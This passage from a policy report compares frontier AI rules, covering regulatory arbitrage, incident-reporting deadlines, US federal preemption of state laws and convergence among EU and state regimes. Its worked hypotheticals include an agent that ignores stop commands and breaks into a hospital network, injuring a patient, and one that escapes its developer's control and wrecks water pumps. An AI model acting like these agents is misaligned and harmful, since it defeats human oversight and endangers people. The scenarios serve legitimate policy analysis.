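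The threat of relocation is therefore a poor reason for Congress to avoid regulating. State legislators have more reason to worry, since export controls don't stop a company from moving from California to Texas. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the model it has trained, regardless of where it is headquartered, so a company that moved to Texas and kept selling in California would probably still have to comply. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but later asked California to extend it, which suggests it wasn't about to leave.

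The AI Act gives developers even less reason to move, because it applies wherever they are based. A European developer such as Mistral would gain little by moving to America unless it also gave up its European customers.

### Countries that offer lighter rules

Some governments still hope to attract AI companies with light regulation. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, courted American technology executives in 2024 by promising few rules. In October 2025 OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy signed a non-binding letter of intent for a data centre in Argentina that could cost up to $25 billion. But Argentina also offers large investors tax cuts and long-term guarantees against changes in the law, so the plan isn't good evidence that light AI rules attracted OpenAI.

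The Gulf states compete for AI companies mainly by offering energy and money. In its release notes for October 2026, OpenAI mentioned an option to run models in the United Arab Emirates. But companies need the US government's permission to send advanced American chips there, so they can't use the country to escape American control.

In both places, OpenAI would be moving computers but keeping its legal home, so it would still have duties under the AI Act and have to answer American subpoenas.

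### What happened in banking

Economists have measured arbitrage more precisely in banking, where governments have collected figures on lending for decades. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) studied lending from 26 countries to 120 others and found that banks sent more money to countries with fewer regulations. But the effect was much stronger where the receiving country was developed and protected property and creditors well. Light rules alone didn't attract much money, so deregulation alone may not attract AI companies either.

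A British case gives a better idea of the size of the problem. Before the financial crisis, Britain's financial regulator set a separate capital requirement for each bank it supervised, the minimum amount of its own funds the bank had to hold against losses. Foreign banks' branches in Britain lent to similar customers but followed their home countries' capital rules. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) found that when the regulator raised requirements, the banks it supervised lent less and the foreign branches lent more, offsetting about a third of the reduction.

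Two-thirds of the effect remained, so the rule was still worth having if its aim was to restrain lending. The rest was lost because borrowers could get much the same loan from a lender outside the rule. The AI Act leaves less room for this because it also covers foreign developers. The nearest equivalent would be a customer switching to a cheaper model below the Act's training threshold, or downloading open weights from a developer the Commission couldn't easily punish.

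Frontier AI developers also can't move as quickly as banks, which can start lending in another country within a month, because data centres take years to build. And there are only a few frontier developers, so a regulator can watch each of them, which it can't do with every loan. The banking figure is therefore less useful as an estimate for AI than as a caution against assuming that avoidance is either trivial or total.

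### What happened in Ireland

Data protection enforcement in Ireland is a closer comparison, because it involves some of the same companies. The Irish regulator leads most of the EU's cases against American technology companies, and critics have long accused it of being too lenient. The fines it proposed were lower than the final ones, which supports that criticism.

| Case | Fine the Irish regulator proposed | Final fine |
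|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook's advertising, January 2023 | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Meta's transfers of data to the US, May 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

In each case regulators in other member states objected, and the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, overruled Ireland. Being based in Ireland delayed the companies' penalties but didn't prevent them. A campaign group filed the complaint about Facebook's advertising on the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and the decision came more than four and a half years later.

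AI developers have also chosen Ireland as their European base. In 2023 OpenAI had no base in Europe, so each national data protection regulator could act on its own, and Italy's suspended ChatGPT for about a month. In February 2024 OpenAI made its Irish company responsible for its European users' data, which made Ireland's regulator the lead authority. OpenAI may have had other reasons to choose Dublin, where Google and Meta already had large offices.

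Ireland's data protection regulator, which critics called the weakest in Europe, helped to cause some of the best-known AI delays. Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard in June 2023 after the regulator complained that it had received too little information. A year later, Meta paused its plan to train models on Europeans' posts at the regulator's request. The regulator may have found it easier to ask a company to wait before a launch than to fine it years afterwards.

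AI developers can still choose their lead regulator in this way under data protection law, though not under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

Facebook provided perhaps the clearest case of a company moving to avoid a rule, although it moved users' contracts rather than staff or computers. In April 2018, a month before the GDPR took effect, it decided to change its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America would have a contract with its American company instead of its Irish one. Facebook said it would offer the same privacy protections everywhere, but those users lost the right to enforce them through Ireland. It left its European users with the Irish company because the GDPR would have protected them whichever company held their contract.

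## What differing rules cost, and the American dispute over state laws

A developer that stays in every market has to follow every market's rules. If that is expensive enough, governments have a good reason to compromise on one rule. Following a single accident through several legal systems shows how much extra work their differences create.

### One accident and four sets of rules

Suppose Fernhill, the invented company whose model crosses the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, has signed the EU's Code of Practice and sells in the EU, Britain, California and New York. At 9 a.m. on Monday 7 June 2027, it learns that an agent running on its model has ignored commands to stop, broken into a hospital group's network and shut down equipment in Dublin and London. A patient in Dublin was injured. Engineers have already disconnected the agent, so nobody is in immediate danger.

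| Who must hear about it | Who must report | First deadline | What the first report must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's frontier AI office | Fernhill | Thursday 10 June, 9 a.m. (72 hours) | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model |
| The EU's AI Office | Fernhill | Saturday 12 June (five days) | Dates, harm, victims, chain of events, the model and its role, Fernhill's response, and any advice to officials |
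| California's Office of Emergency Services | Fernhill | Tuesday 22 June (15 days) | The same four items as New York |
| The British cyber regulator for health | The London hospital, if the cyber rules cover it | 72 hours after the hospital finds out | What happened and how it affected the service |

The American entries follow the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and AGORA's copy of SB 53. Neither text limits the reporting duty to injuries inside the state, so Fernhill must report a patient's injury in Dublin to both states. The EU entry follows the Code, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The AI Act itself requires a report "without undue delay", so a developer that hasn't signed the Code has more room to argue about timing.

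The deadlines would change if the facts were different. If the agent were still threatening lives, both states would give Fernhill 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. The Code allows two days if an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and ten days if someone dies.

Fernhill has no general duty to tell a British authority, because Britain's cyber rules apply to the hospital. The UK government's *Incident reporting* says the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require a brief notice within 24 hours and a fuller report after 72. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) expects the new rules to take effect only around 2028. The Commons business committee also wants mandatory reports of AI incidents and near misses, which could require Fernhill to file another report.

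### Duplicated work and real conflict

Most of Fernhill's extra work is duplication. California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same words and ask for the same four items, so Fernhill can write one document and send it to both states. Sending it by Thursday morning meets both deadlines. The EU report needs more detail, but Fernhill can base it on the same investigation.

Under the EU's rules, Fernhill must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. That report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed. The states let a developer amend its report but don't require it to.

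The harder task is deciding which laws apply. If the agent had hurt nobody, Fernhill would still have to tell the EU about a serious cyberattack, while the two states would probably not require a report. Its lawyers therefore have to apply different tests in the first few days, when engineers may not yet know what happened. Fernhill could avoid some of this work by reporting to the EU and both states, but the states can pass reports to other agencies, so its lawyers would want to check every version of the report carefully.

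None of these laws forbids what another requires. A conflict could arise if American officials decided that the root-cause analysis contained sensitive security information and told Fernhill not to send it abroad. No current rule prevents Fernhill from sending it, though the US government did stop foreigners from using two Anthropic models in June 2026.

If each additional report takes 200 hours of lawyers' and engineers' time at $500 an hour, it would cost Fernhill $100,000, or 0.05% of its $200 million in annual revenue. Serious incidents should also be rare. On these assumptions, duplicate reporting is a nuisance but a poor reason on its own to abolish any of the laws.

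Governments can also remove duplication without merging their rules into one law. The AI Act places a separate reporting duty on companies that make high-risk AI systems. Latham & Watkins report that, in sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, the Commission's draft guidance would limit this duty to breaches of fundamental rights. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* describes a wider EU package intended to streamline reporting under data protection, cybersecurity and financial law.

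### How CCIA arrived at $600 billion

The best-known figure in the American debate is far larger. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), the Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. CFO Dive reports that the association lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google.

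About $561 billion of the total is extra tax revenue. CCIA starts with a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035. CCIA phases in that gain year by year, which adds about $3.2 trillion to GDP over the decade, and assumes that the government collects 17.3% of that added GDP in tax.

CCIA's estimate is weak because it attributes all of AI's projected benefit to preemption. It compares a forecast that includes AI's gains, labeled "GDP with federal preemption," with a baseline that excludes them, as if AI would add nothing to the economy while states kept their laws. If state laws instead reduced the benefit by a tenth, the lost revenue would be about $56 billion. CCIA gives no evidence of how much state laws would reduce it.

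The remaining $39 billion comes from cheaper government contracts. CCIA expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. It estimates that AI makes workers who use it 15% more productive, assumes that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%, and multiplies the two to get a saving of 3%. The multiplication is valid only if another 20% of all workers start using AI. If half already did, a 20% increase in users would add a tenth of the workforce, and the saving would fall to about $20 billion. Contractors would also have to pass the full saving on to the government.

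CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, has published another version of the calculation, with a total of at most $269 billion. Its procurement saving is higher, at $65 billion, and its tax gain is much lower (Wagener). The large gap between two versions by the same economist is another reason to treat the total as a lobbying figure.

CCIA also counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its data end in July, before California and New York enacted their frontier laws, so neither is among the 131. A short law on deepfakes counts the same as a demanding one on hiring software.

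### What the European figures measure

The European Commission published lower figures when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. For an average high-risk system costing about €170,000, its explanatory memorandum estimated that the supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on checking compliance. Together these come to between 5% and 9% of the price. Organisations using the system could spend a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

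American opponents of state laws prefer the higher estimate, which puts compliance costs at about 17% of the cost of building a regulated system, or about €29,000 for a €170,000 system. The App Association (2025), a trade group, takes this estimate from an EU-funded study. The estimate assumes that a company has none of the required practices in place, so a developer that already tests and documents its software would pay less.

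Both European estimates measure the cost of obeying one law, not the cost of having several. If Congress replaced all state laws with a single, equally demanding federal law, companies would save on duplicate work but still pay for the testing. The estimates cover high-risk uses such as recruitment software and predate the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

There seems to be no independent estimate of what differing rules cost a frontier developer. The state laws are worded similarly, which suggests the cost is small for now, but it could grow if states began to require different tests or different safeguards in the model itself.

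### Who bears the cost

Compliance has a large fixed cost, so it burdens small companies most. Suppose each additional set of rules requires five specialists at $300,000 a year each. That $1.5 million a year would be less than 0.01% of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion, 0.75% for Fernhill, and 50% for a start-up that takes in $3 million.

The start-up isn't a frontier developer, so the frontier laws don't apply to it, but it may sell hiring or lending software in states that regulate those uses. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce reports that 65% of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws (Crenshaw). He also says a California privacy rule on algorithms could cost businesses more than $500 million. The survey measures worry rather than spending, and one state's expensive rule isn't evidence that several states' rules conflict.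 Still, small deployers plausibly have the most to gain from uniform rules.

Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, gave a better example of conflict at a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026. Some online safety laws require services to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal information that services could collect or keep to do so. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports Schruers's warning that small companies may withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult.

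Deployers also have to report incidents under rules for their own sectors. British financial rules require an initial notice within 24 hours of detecting a reportable incident, or within four hours for a payment company, according to Mishcon de Reya. A single law on frontier models wouldn't remove these duties.

The main federal bills have the same limitation. Both the June 2026 draft and the FRONTIER Act would leave state rules on the use of AI in place. The bills would mostly help large developers, even though small businesses are the most sympathetic example in the case for preemption (federal law overriding state law).

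### The failed moratorium

Congress first considered blocking state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium in a large budget bill, and Senator Ted Cruz introduced a similar version in the Senate. The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank that opposed the moratorium, points out that Cruz's version dropped an exception for criminal laws.

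The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on what a budget bill may contain, raised concerns. Cruz then tied the ban more closely to federal money for broadband. The think tank argued that the new text still amounted to a blanket ban and endangered the whole $42.5 billion broadband programme, as well as the $500 million the bill would add.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The vote showed little support for a long ban with nothing in its place, though not all 99 senators wanted to leave AI entirely to the states, since Cruz himself voted with the majority. Supporters then tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) recounts.

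### The executive order, Colorado and the FTC

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of the broadband money not needed to build networks. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has campaigned against the order.

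Butler argues that a president can't abolish state laws. An executive order directs only federal officials, so the states' laws remained in force. Overriding them requires a valid federal law that conflicts with or expressly displaces them, or a court ruling that they are unconstitutional. But the order could make a state law more expensive to keep, because the state could face lawsuits and lose grants.

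The main test was xAI and the Justice Department's challenge to Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed the new version, which mainly requires companies to give notice when they use AI. EPIC complained that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements.

It is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed. Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025, before the executive order, and businesses in the state had lobbied hard against it. But a lawsuit can help change a law without a court ruling, and this one did not settle the question of federal power.

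The FTC tried another legal argument on 1 July 2026, when it voted 2 to 0 to ask for comments on a policy statement that federal law overrides a law like Colorado's original Act where the two conflict. The executive order had asked the FTC to explain when a state law requiring a model to alter truthful answers would conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices. If Colorado required an answer that the FTC considered deceptive, a company couldn't obey both the state law and the federal ban.

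EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law. A policy statement is only an agency's view of what the law means, so the courts would at least have to agree with the FTC about the conflict. At the end of November the statement was still a proposal. By the time of the vote, Colorado had replaced the law the FTC used as its example.

The White House also pressured individual states. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on frontier developers by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a state House committee approved the bill without dissent, but that it died in the Senate. Fiefia has since won a Senate seat and plans to reintroduce the bill.

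### The case for one national rule

A frontier model is the same product in Ohio as in California, so California's rules for its developer affect Ohioans, who had no vote in making them. A single federal office that received every incident report could also notice that two developers had suffered the same failure, which separate state offices might miss.

Uniform rules also let a company design its compliance once. Schruers says the goal is a harmonised national approach, not preemption itself. He worries that states will define AI products differently, leaving companies unsure which products each law covers. This is a stronger argument than the $600 billion figure because it describes a problem lawyers would have to work out.

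Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that preemption gets harder as states pass more laws. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a January letter from a coalition of groups, proposes temporary preemption while Congress writes a lasting framework. But Congress might never write that framework, and companies with no state rules to follow would have less reason to want it.

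### The case for state experiments

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", an old American phrase for the idea that one state can try a policy before others adopt it. Frontier AI law has worked somewhat like this. New York adopted much of California's law, Illinois added a yearly audit, and the FRONTIER Act includes audits too.

States have also acted faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois enacted frontier laws while Congress was still debating drafts. In June 2026, some 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the proposed three-year freeze. They feared companies would use it to get state measures struck down in court. At the December panel, Fiefia said that three years is a very long time in AI.

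States are imperfect laboratories for AI rules because a developer that sells one model nationwide will often follow the strictest state's rule everywhere. When that happens, researchers can't compare states with and without the rule. They can still learn how each law works in practice, including how many reports an office receives and whether audits find anything. New York's law has not yet taken effect and the Illinois audits begin in 2028, so a freeze now would stop states from acting on most of those lessons.

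Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep state control over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. This is close to the division in the FRONTIER Act, although his own bill would have regulated frontier developers as well.

### How a ceiling and a floor differ

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors and set conditions on what their own agencies buy.

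On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, published a summary that changes this to a floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Trahan hadn't released the full text by the end of the month.

A Senate draft by the Republican Marsha Blackburn offers a third option, which would override a state law only where it conflicts with the federal one, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. The table compares the three options in a case where federal law requires Fernhill to report an incident within 72 hours. One state allows 15 days, as California does, and an invented state allows only 24 hours.

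| Form of preemption | The 15-day state rule | The 24-hour state rule | What Fernhill must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Gives way | Gives way | Report to the federal government within 72 hours |
| Floor | Gives way | Survives | Report to the strict state within 24 hours and to the federal government within 72 |
| Conflict only | Survives | Survives | Meet all three deadlines, because it can obey every law at once |

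A federal floor at least as strict as every state's law would give companies a single rule, as a ceiling would, until a state passed something stricter. Butler therefore wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Industry could get much of the uniformity it wants this way, but it would face stricter duties and have no guarantee that the rule would stay uniform.

### Who would decide which law is stricter

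Whole laws are harder to rank than deadlines. Suppose a state requires reports within 24 hours, but only when someone is hurt, while the federal law allows 72 hours and covers any loss of control. The state law is stricter about injuries and weaker about everything else. If a judge compared each provision separately, Fernhill would have to follow the 24-hour rule for injuries and the federal rule for other incidents. If the judge compared the laws as a whole, the judge would have to choose one of them.

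Federal law has set a minimum standard for health privacy in the United States for more than 20 years. The privacy rule under HIPAA, the health insurance law, overrides conflicting state laws but keeps state privacy provisions that are "more stringent", a phrase defined in federal regulations. Hospitals have to compare state and federal rules provision by provision and often follow a mixture of the two. This protects patients in strict states, but hospitals still have to do much of the legal work that preemption was supposed to save.

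Unless Trahan's final text names someone else, courts would probably decide which AI laws were stricter, after a developer or the federal government sued. That could take years, and courts in different parts of the country could disagree. It would be quicker for Congress to ask an agency to decide in advance. But the agency would answer to the president, and the current administration has a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.

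Another possibility is waivers, which Hung (2026) discusses alongside federal baselines. American car pollution law has long let California ask the Environmental Protection Agency for permission to set stricter standards than the national ones. Presidents have disagreed sharply about whether to grant that permission, so a waiver system for AI would also depend on who was in the White House.

### The incoming Congress

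Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. They will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Their victory makes a ceiling on state law much less likely. Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes. Her new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

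Democrats can't pass such a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. President Trump, whose March framework called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", could also veto a floor that left stricter state laws in place. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Companies also have reason to resist a floor, because many of the differences between state laws that they complain about could remain.

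The states may therefore act first. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments. Fiefia's bill would give Utah a 15-day reporting rule like California's, a child protection plan for large chatbots, and a right for whistleblowers to sue. The reporting rule would add little work for a developer that already reports to California, but the chatbot plan would be a new kind of duty. At the December panel, Butler didn't expect a federal AI law within a year, and Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one. Schruers expected some movement but questioned how far it would go.

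## How far the regimes already agree

Existing rules for frontier developers have been growing more alike, although no treaty or international regulator arranged this and Congress may take years to pass a national law. California, New York and Illinois ask the same companies for much the same documents, and the EU asks for similar ones.

The American think tank CSIS compared nine frameworks as they stood in June 2026. Six are American state bills. Three of these are now law (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315), California's SB 1047 was vetoed, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were pending at the time. The other three frameworks are the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, promises companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal Anthropic wrote for legislators.

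CSIS found that all nine regimes call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess whether their models could be dangerous, and take steps to reduce the risks. Eight also call for protecting model weights from theft, and seven protect whistleblowers.

These weren't nine independent decisions, however. The state legislators read one another's bills, and one of the nine is a company's proposal. The comparison also leaves out China, Japan and South Korea, and Britain has no frontier law to include. The comparison is therefore mainly evidence of agreement between the EU and a few American states.

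### Where the rules differ

CSIS found four differences in scope, starting with who has duties. Most of the frameworks apply only to developers, but SB 1047 would also have covered companies that supply computing power, and the Illinois and Michigan texts set rules for auditors.

The frameworks also set different thresholds for computing power. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations and about 15 more above only the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. On those figures, the EU's rules covered about six times as many models. The true numbers may be higher, because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use.

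Third, the regimes differ in which risks a developer must consider. The American bills cover weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out with little human control. Most of the bills also cover loss of control over the model. The EU also includes large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

Finally, the regimes differ on how bad an outcome must be before a developer has to report it. Suppose an agent escapes its developer's control and wrecks a city's water pumps, causing $50 million in damage but no injuries. The EU's Code calls for a report within two days if the disruption is serious and irreversible. The three state laws probably wouldn't require one, because nobody was hurt and the damage is far below their $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

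Some details in CSIS's comparison don't match the laws. It gives Illinois a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, but the Illinois General Assembly's bill set the deadline at 72 hours, and Illinois Senate Republicans (2026) give the same figure for the signed law. CSIS also dates SB 53 from January 2027, but the correct date is January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

The table uses the legal texts: the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois bill.

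| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Who needs a framework | Every signatory with such a model | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
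| What the public sees | A summary of the framework, if needed to assess or reduce risk | The framework, with redactions | Same as California | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report |
| What the authority receives | The unredacted framework and a detailed report on each model | Summaries of risks from internal use | Same as California; the regulator may ask for more | Summaries of risks from internal use, and the redacted audit report |
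| Rule on dangerous models | Don't proceed unless the risk is acceptable | Follow your own framework | Follow your own framework | Follow your own framework |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | Disclose how far outsiders were involved | Same as California | Yearly audit of compliance |
| Deadline for first incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger |
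| Whistleblower protection | Mainly through a separate EU law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |

The texts agree less than CSIS's four shared measures suggest. The American laws centre on publication, which is secondary in the EU. A developer that signs the Code must publish a summary of its framework only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, but it must give the AI Office the full framework and a report on each model. California mostly relies on the public to read what companies publish. The Code allows redactions in the model report only where a national security law requires them. That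 exception could become important for American developers if the US government classifies more of its test results.

The duty to reduce risk differs even more. Under the Code, a developer may go ahead with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. It chooses the criteria but has to justify them to the AI Office. The state laws require a developer only to follow its own framework, even if that framework is lax.

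### How the rules came to look alike

The best evidence of copying is in New York's law. Its opening findings list "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among AI's benefits. Wildfires are a more natural concern for legislators in California, whose SB 53 contains the same phrase. New York also adopted California's definitions of a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident almost word for word, and Illinois used them too.

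California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had encouraged this by calling SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. But California had also borrowed. New York's legislature passed its original bill in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the California law as mirroring New York's bill. SB 53 also drew on an expert report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* traces much of the Illinois law to the California and New York laws.

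Much of the content of these laws came from the companies. California and New York both state in their laws that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks as "an industry best practice". All three states let a developer include its required report on a new model in a system card, which many companies already published with their models. Anthropic released its proposal while the states were debating their bills, and recommended it to legislators at every level of government. The states then added fines and compulsory deadlines for reporting incidents, which no company could have imposed on its rivals.

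The Seoul commitments, which date from an AI summit in May 2024, may have spread these practices among companies. The 20 leading companies that signed them promised to publish safety frameworks, assess and reduce severe risks, and withhold any model whose risks they considered unacceptable. CSIS thinks the text was probably negotiated with the companies in the weeks before the summit, so it may record what they were already willing to do.

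The Seoul commitments came before the EU's Code and the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, but only the Code contains a version of their most demanding promise, to withhold dangerous models. New York's original bill would have made this a legal duty, but legislators removed the provision.

There is less evidence that the states copied the EU. Their threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The states also chose a narrower list of risks than the EU did. CSIS therefore doubts that the Brussels effect explains the similarities, though the University of Turku account describes the EU as exporting its standards to multinational companies.

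One Illinois bill does show the EU's influence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which is separate from SB 315, would protect developers from liability for some severe harms if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Developers could meet those conditions by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements, so at least one state legislator was willing to accept European rules in place of American ones.

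The EU may also have influenced US states indirectly. A developer that already writes a framework for the EU has less reason to oppose a state law that requires one, such as California's SB 53. This is plausible, but OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice and still opposed SB 53.

CSIS attributes the agreement to "coevolution", meaning that the rules developed side by side with help from many of the same people. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped lead another of the Code's working groups and co-wrote the California expert report. The same few companies and many of the same civil society groups lobbied in each place.

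Shared advisers and company practice can explain why the EU and California chose similar measures, and copying explains why three states used the same sentences. Because New York and Illinois adopted California's wording before anyone could see its results, agreement among the states is weak evidence that the measures work.

### The same promise with different consequences

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to test every new model for the ability to attack power grids, then rushes out a model without running the test.

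If the company had signed only the Seoul commitments, it would have broken its word, but no authority could fine it. Customers and journalists might criticise it if they found out.

In California, the company would have broken the law, but the attorney general could sue only after learning about the missing test, perhaps from a whistleblower. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to check whether developers follow their own frameworks.

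From 2028, Illinois's yearly audit would probably reveal the missing test, but the model might have been on sale for months by then.

In the EU, a developer that follows the Code must normally give the AI Office its test results by the time it releases the model. It must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the Office asks. Officials could therefore notice a missing test without waiting for a whistleblower or an audit. The possible fine is also far larger than in the states.

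All four regimes ask developers to assess risk, but a developer that skips the assessment is much more likely to be caught under some regimes than others. Prabhakar and colleagues score national AI policies on what they provide on paper, and they also don't treat a written commitment as proof of compliance.

So far, there is little evidence of how the rules work in practice. Only California's of the three state laws is in force. California will publish yearly summaries of incidents from January 2027 and New York from 2028, while Illinois will publish its first by 2029. The European Commission had announced no penalties under its rules for general-purpose models by October 2026. The AI Office's better access to information will matter only if its small staff has time to read the reports and is willing to act on them.

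### Closer rules and worse trade relations

The EU and the United States have moved somewhat closer since 2025. The EU postponed its high-risk rules and reduced some burdens on companies, while three American states enacted binding laws. The federal government also became more interested in testing after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026. CSIS reports that the White House briefly considered a government review of the most capable models before their release. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of releasing them only once they had been "proven safe". The June executive order made the review voluntary.

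Labelling AI-generated content is another area of agreement, and this one includes China. The University of Turku account finds that the EU, China and several American state proposals all require companies to disclose when AI made an image or text. The EU's disclosure rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, though Soares notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks.

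Diplomacy has produced less agreement. The United States and Britain did not sign the declaration at the 2025 AI summit in Paris. The United States and the EU still cooperate through the G7 and the OECD, while China puts more emphasis on the United Nations.

The most serious dispute is over the EU's fines on American technology companies. In September 2025 President Trump threatened a trade investigation after the EU fined Google about $3.5 billion, according to The Washington Times (2025). He proposed to use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government respond to unfair foreign trade practices with tariffs and other penalties.

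In December the US Trade Representative went further and named European companies that might face fees or restrictions. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists the software company SAP, the delivery company DHL and Mistral AI among them. According to Fortune (2025), a European Commission spokesperson replied that its rules "apply equally and fairly" to every company operating in the EU.

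By April 2026 American and EU officials were in talks over the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank ITIF, set out how the United States could retaliate if the talks failed. On 23 July the Commission imposed its €890 million fine on Google, and Trump announced a formal trade investigation the next day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

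None of these fines came under the AI Act. But nine days after Trump's announcement, the Commission gained the power to fine AI developers, and most of the leading developers are American. Mistral is on the list, so the EU's best-known AI developer could suffer for fines that the Commission imposes on its rivals.

This pressure could make the regimes either more or less alike. If the Commission avoids fining American developers, the AI Act will work more like a disclosure law, which will bring it closer to California's law without a change to its text. If the Commission imposes fines and Washington responds with tariffs, American politicians may find it harder to support anything that resembles a European rule. CSIS seems aware of this danger, since it urges the US government not to regard the state laws as imports from Europe.

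### Whether they have agreed on too little

Rules that spread because companies already accept them may not demand much. CSIS calls the shared measures the "minimum common denominator" and shows what legislators gave up to reach it. None of the newer state bills requires developers to be able to shut a model down, as SB 1047 would have. California and New York both dropped compulsory outside evaluation before finalizing their laws. A California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

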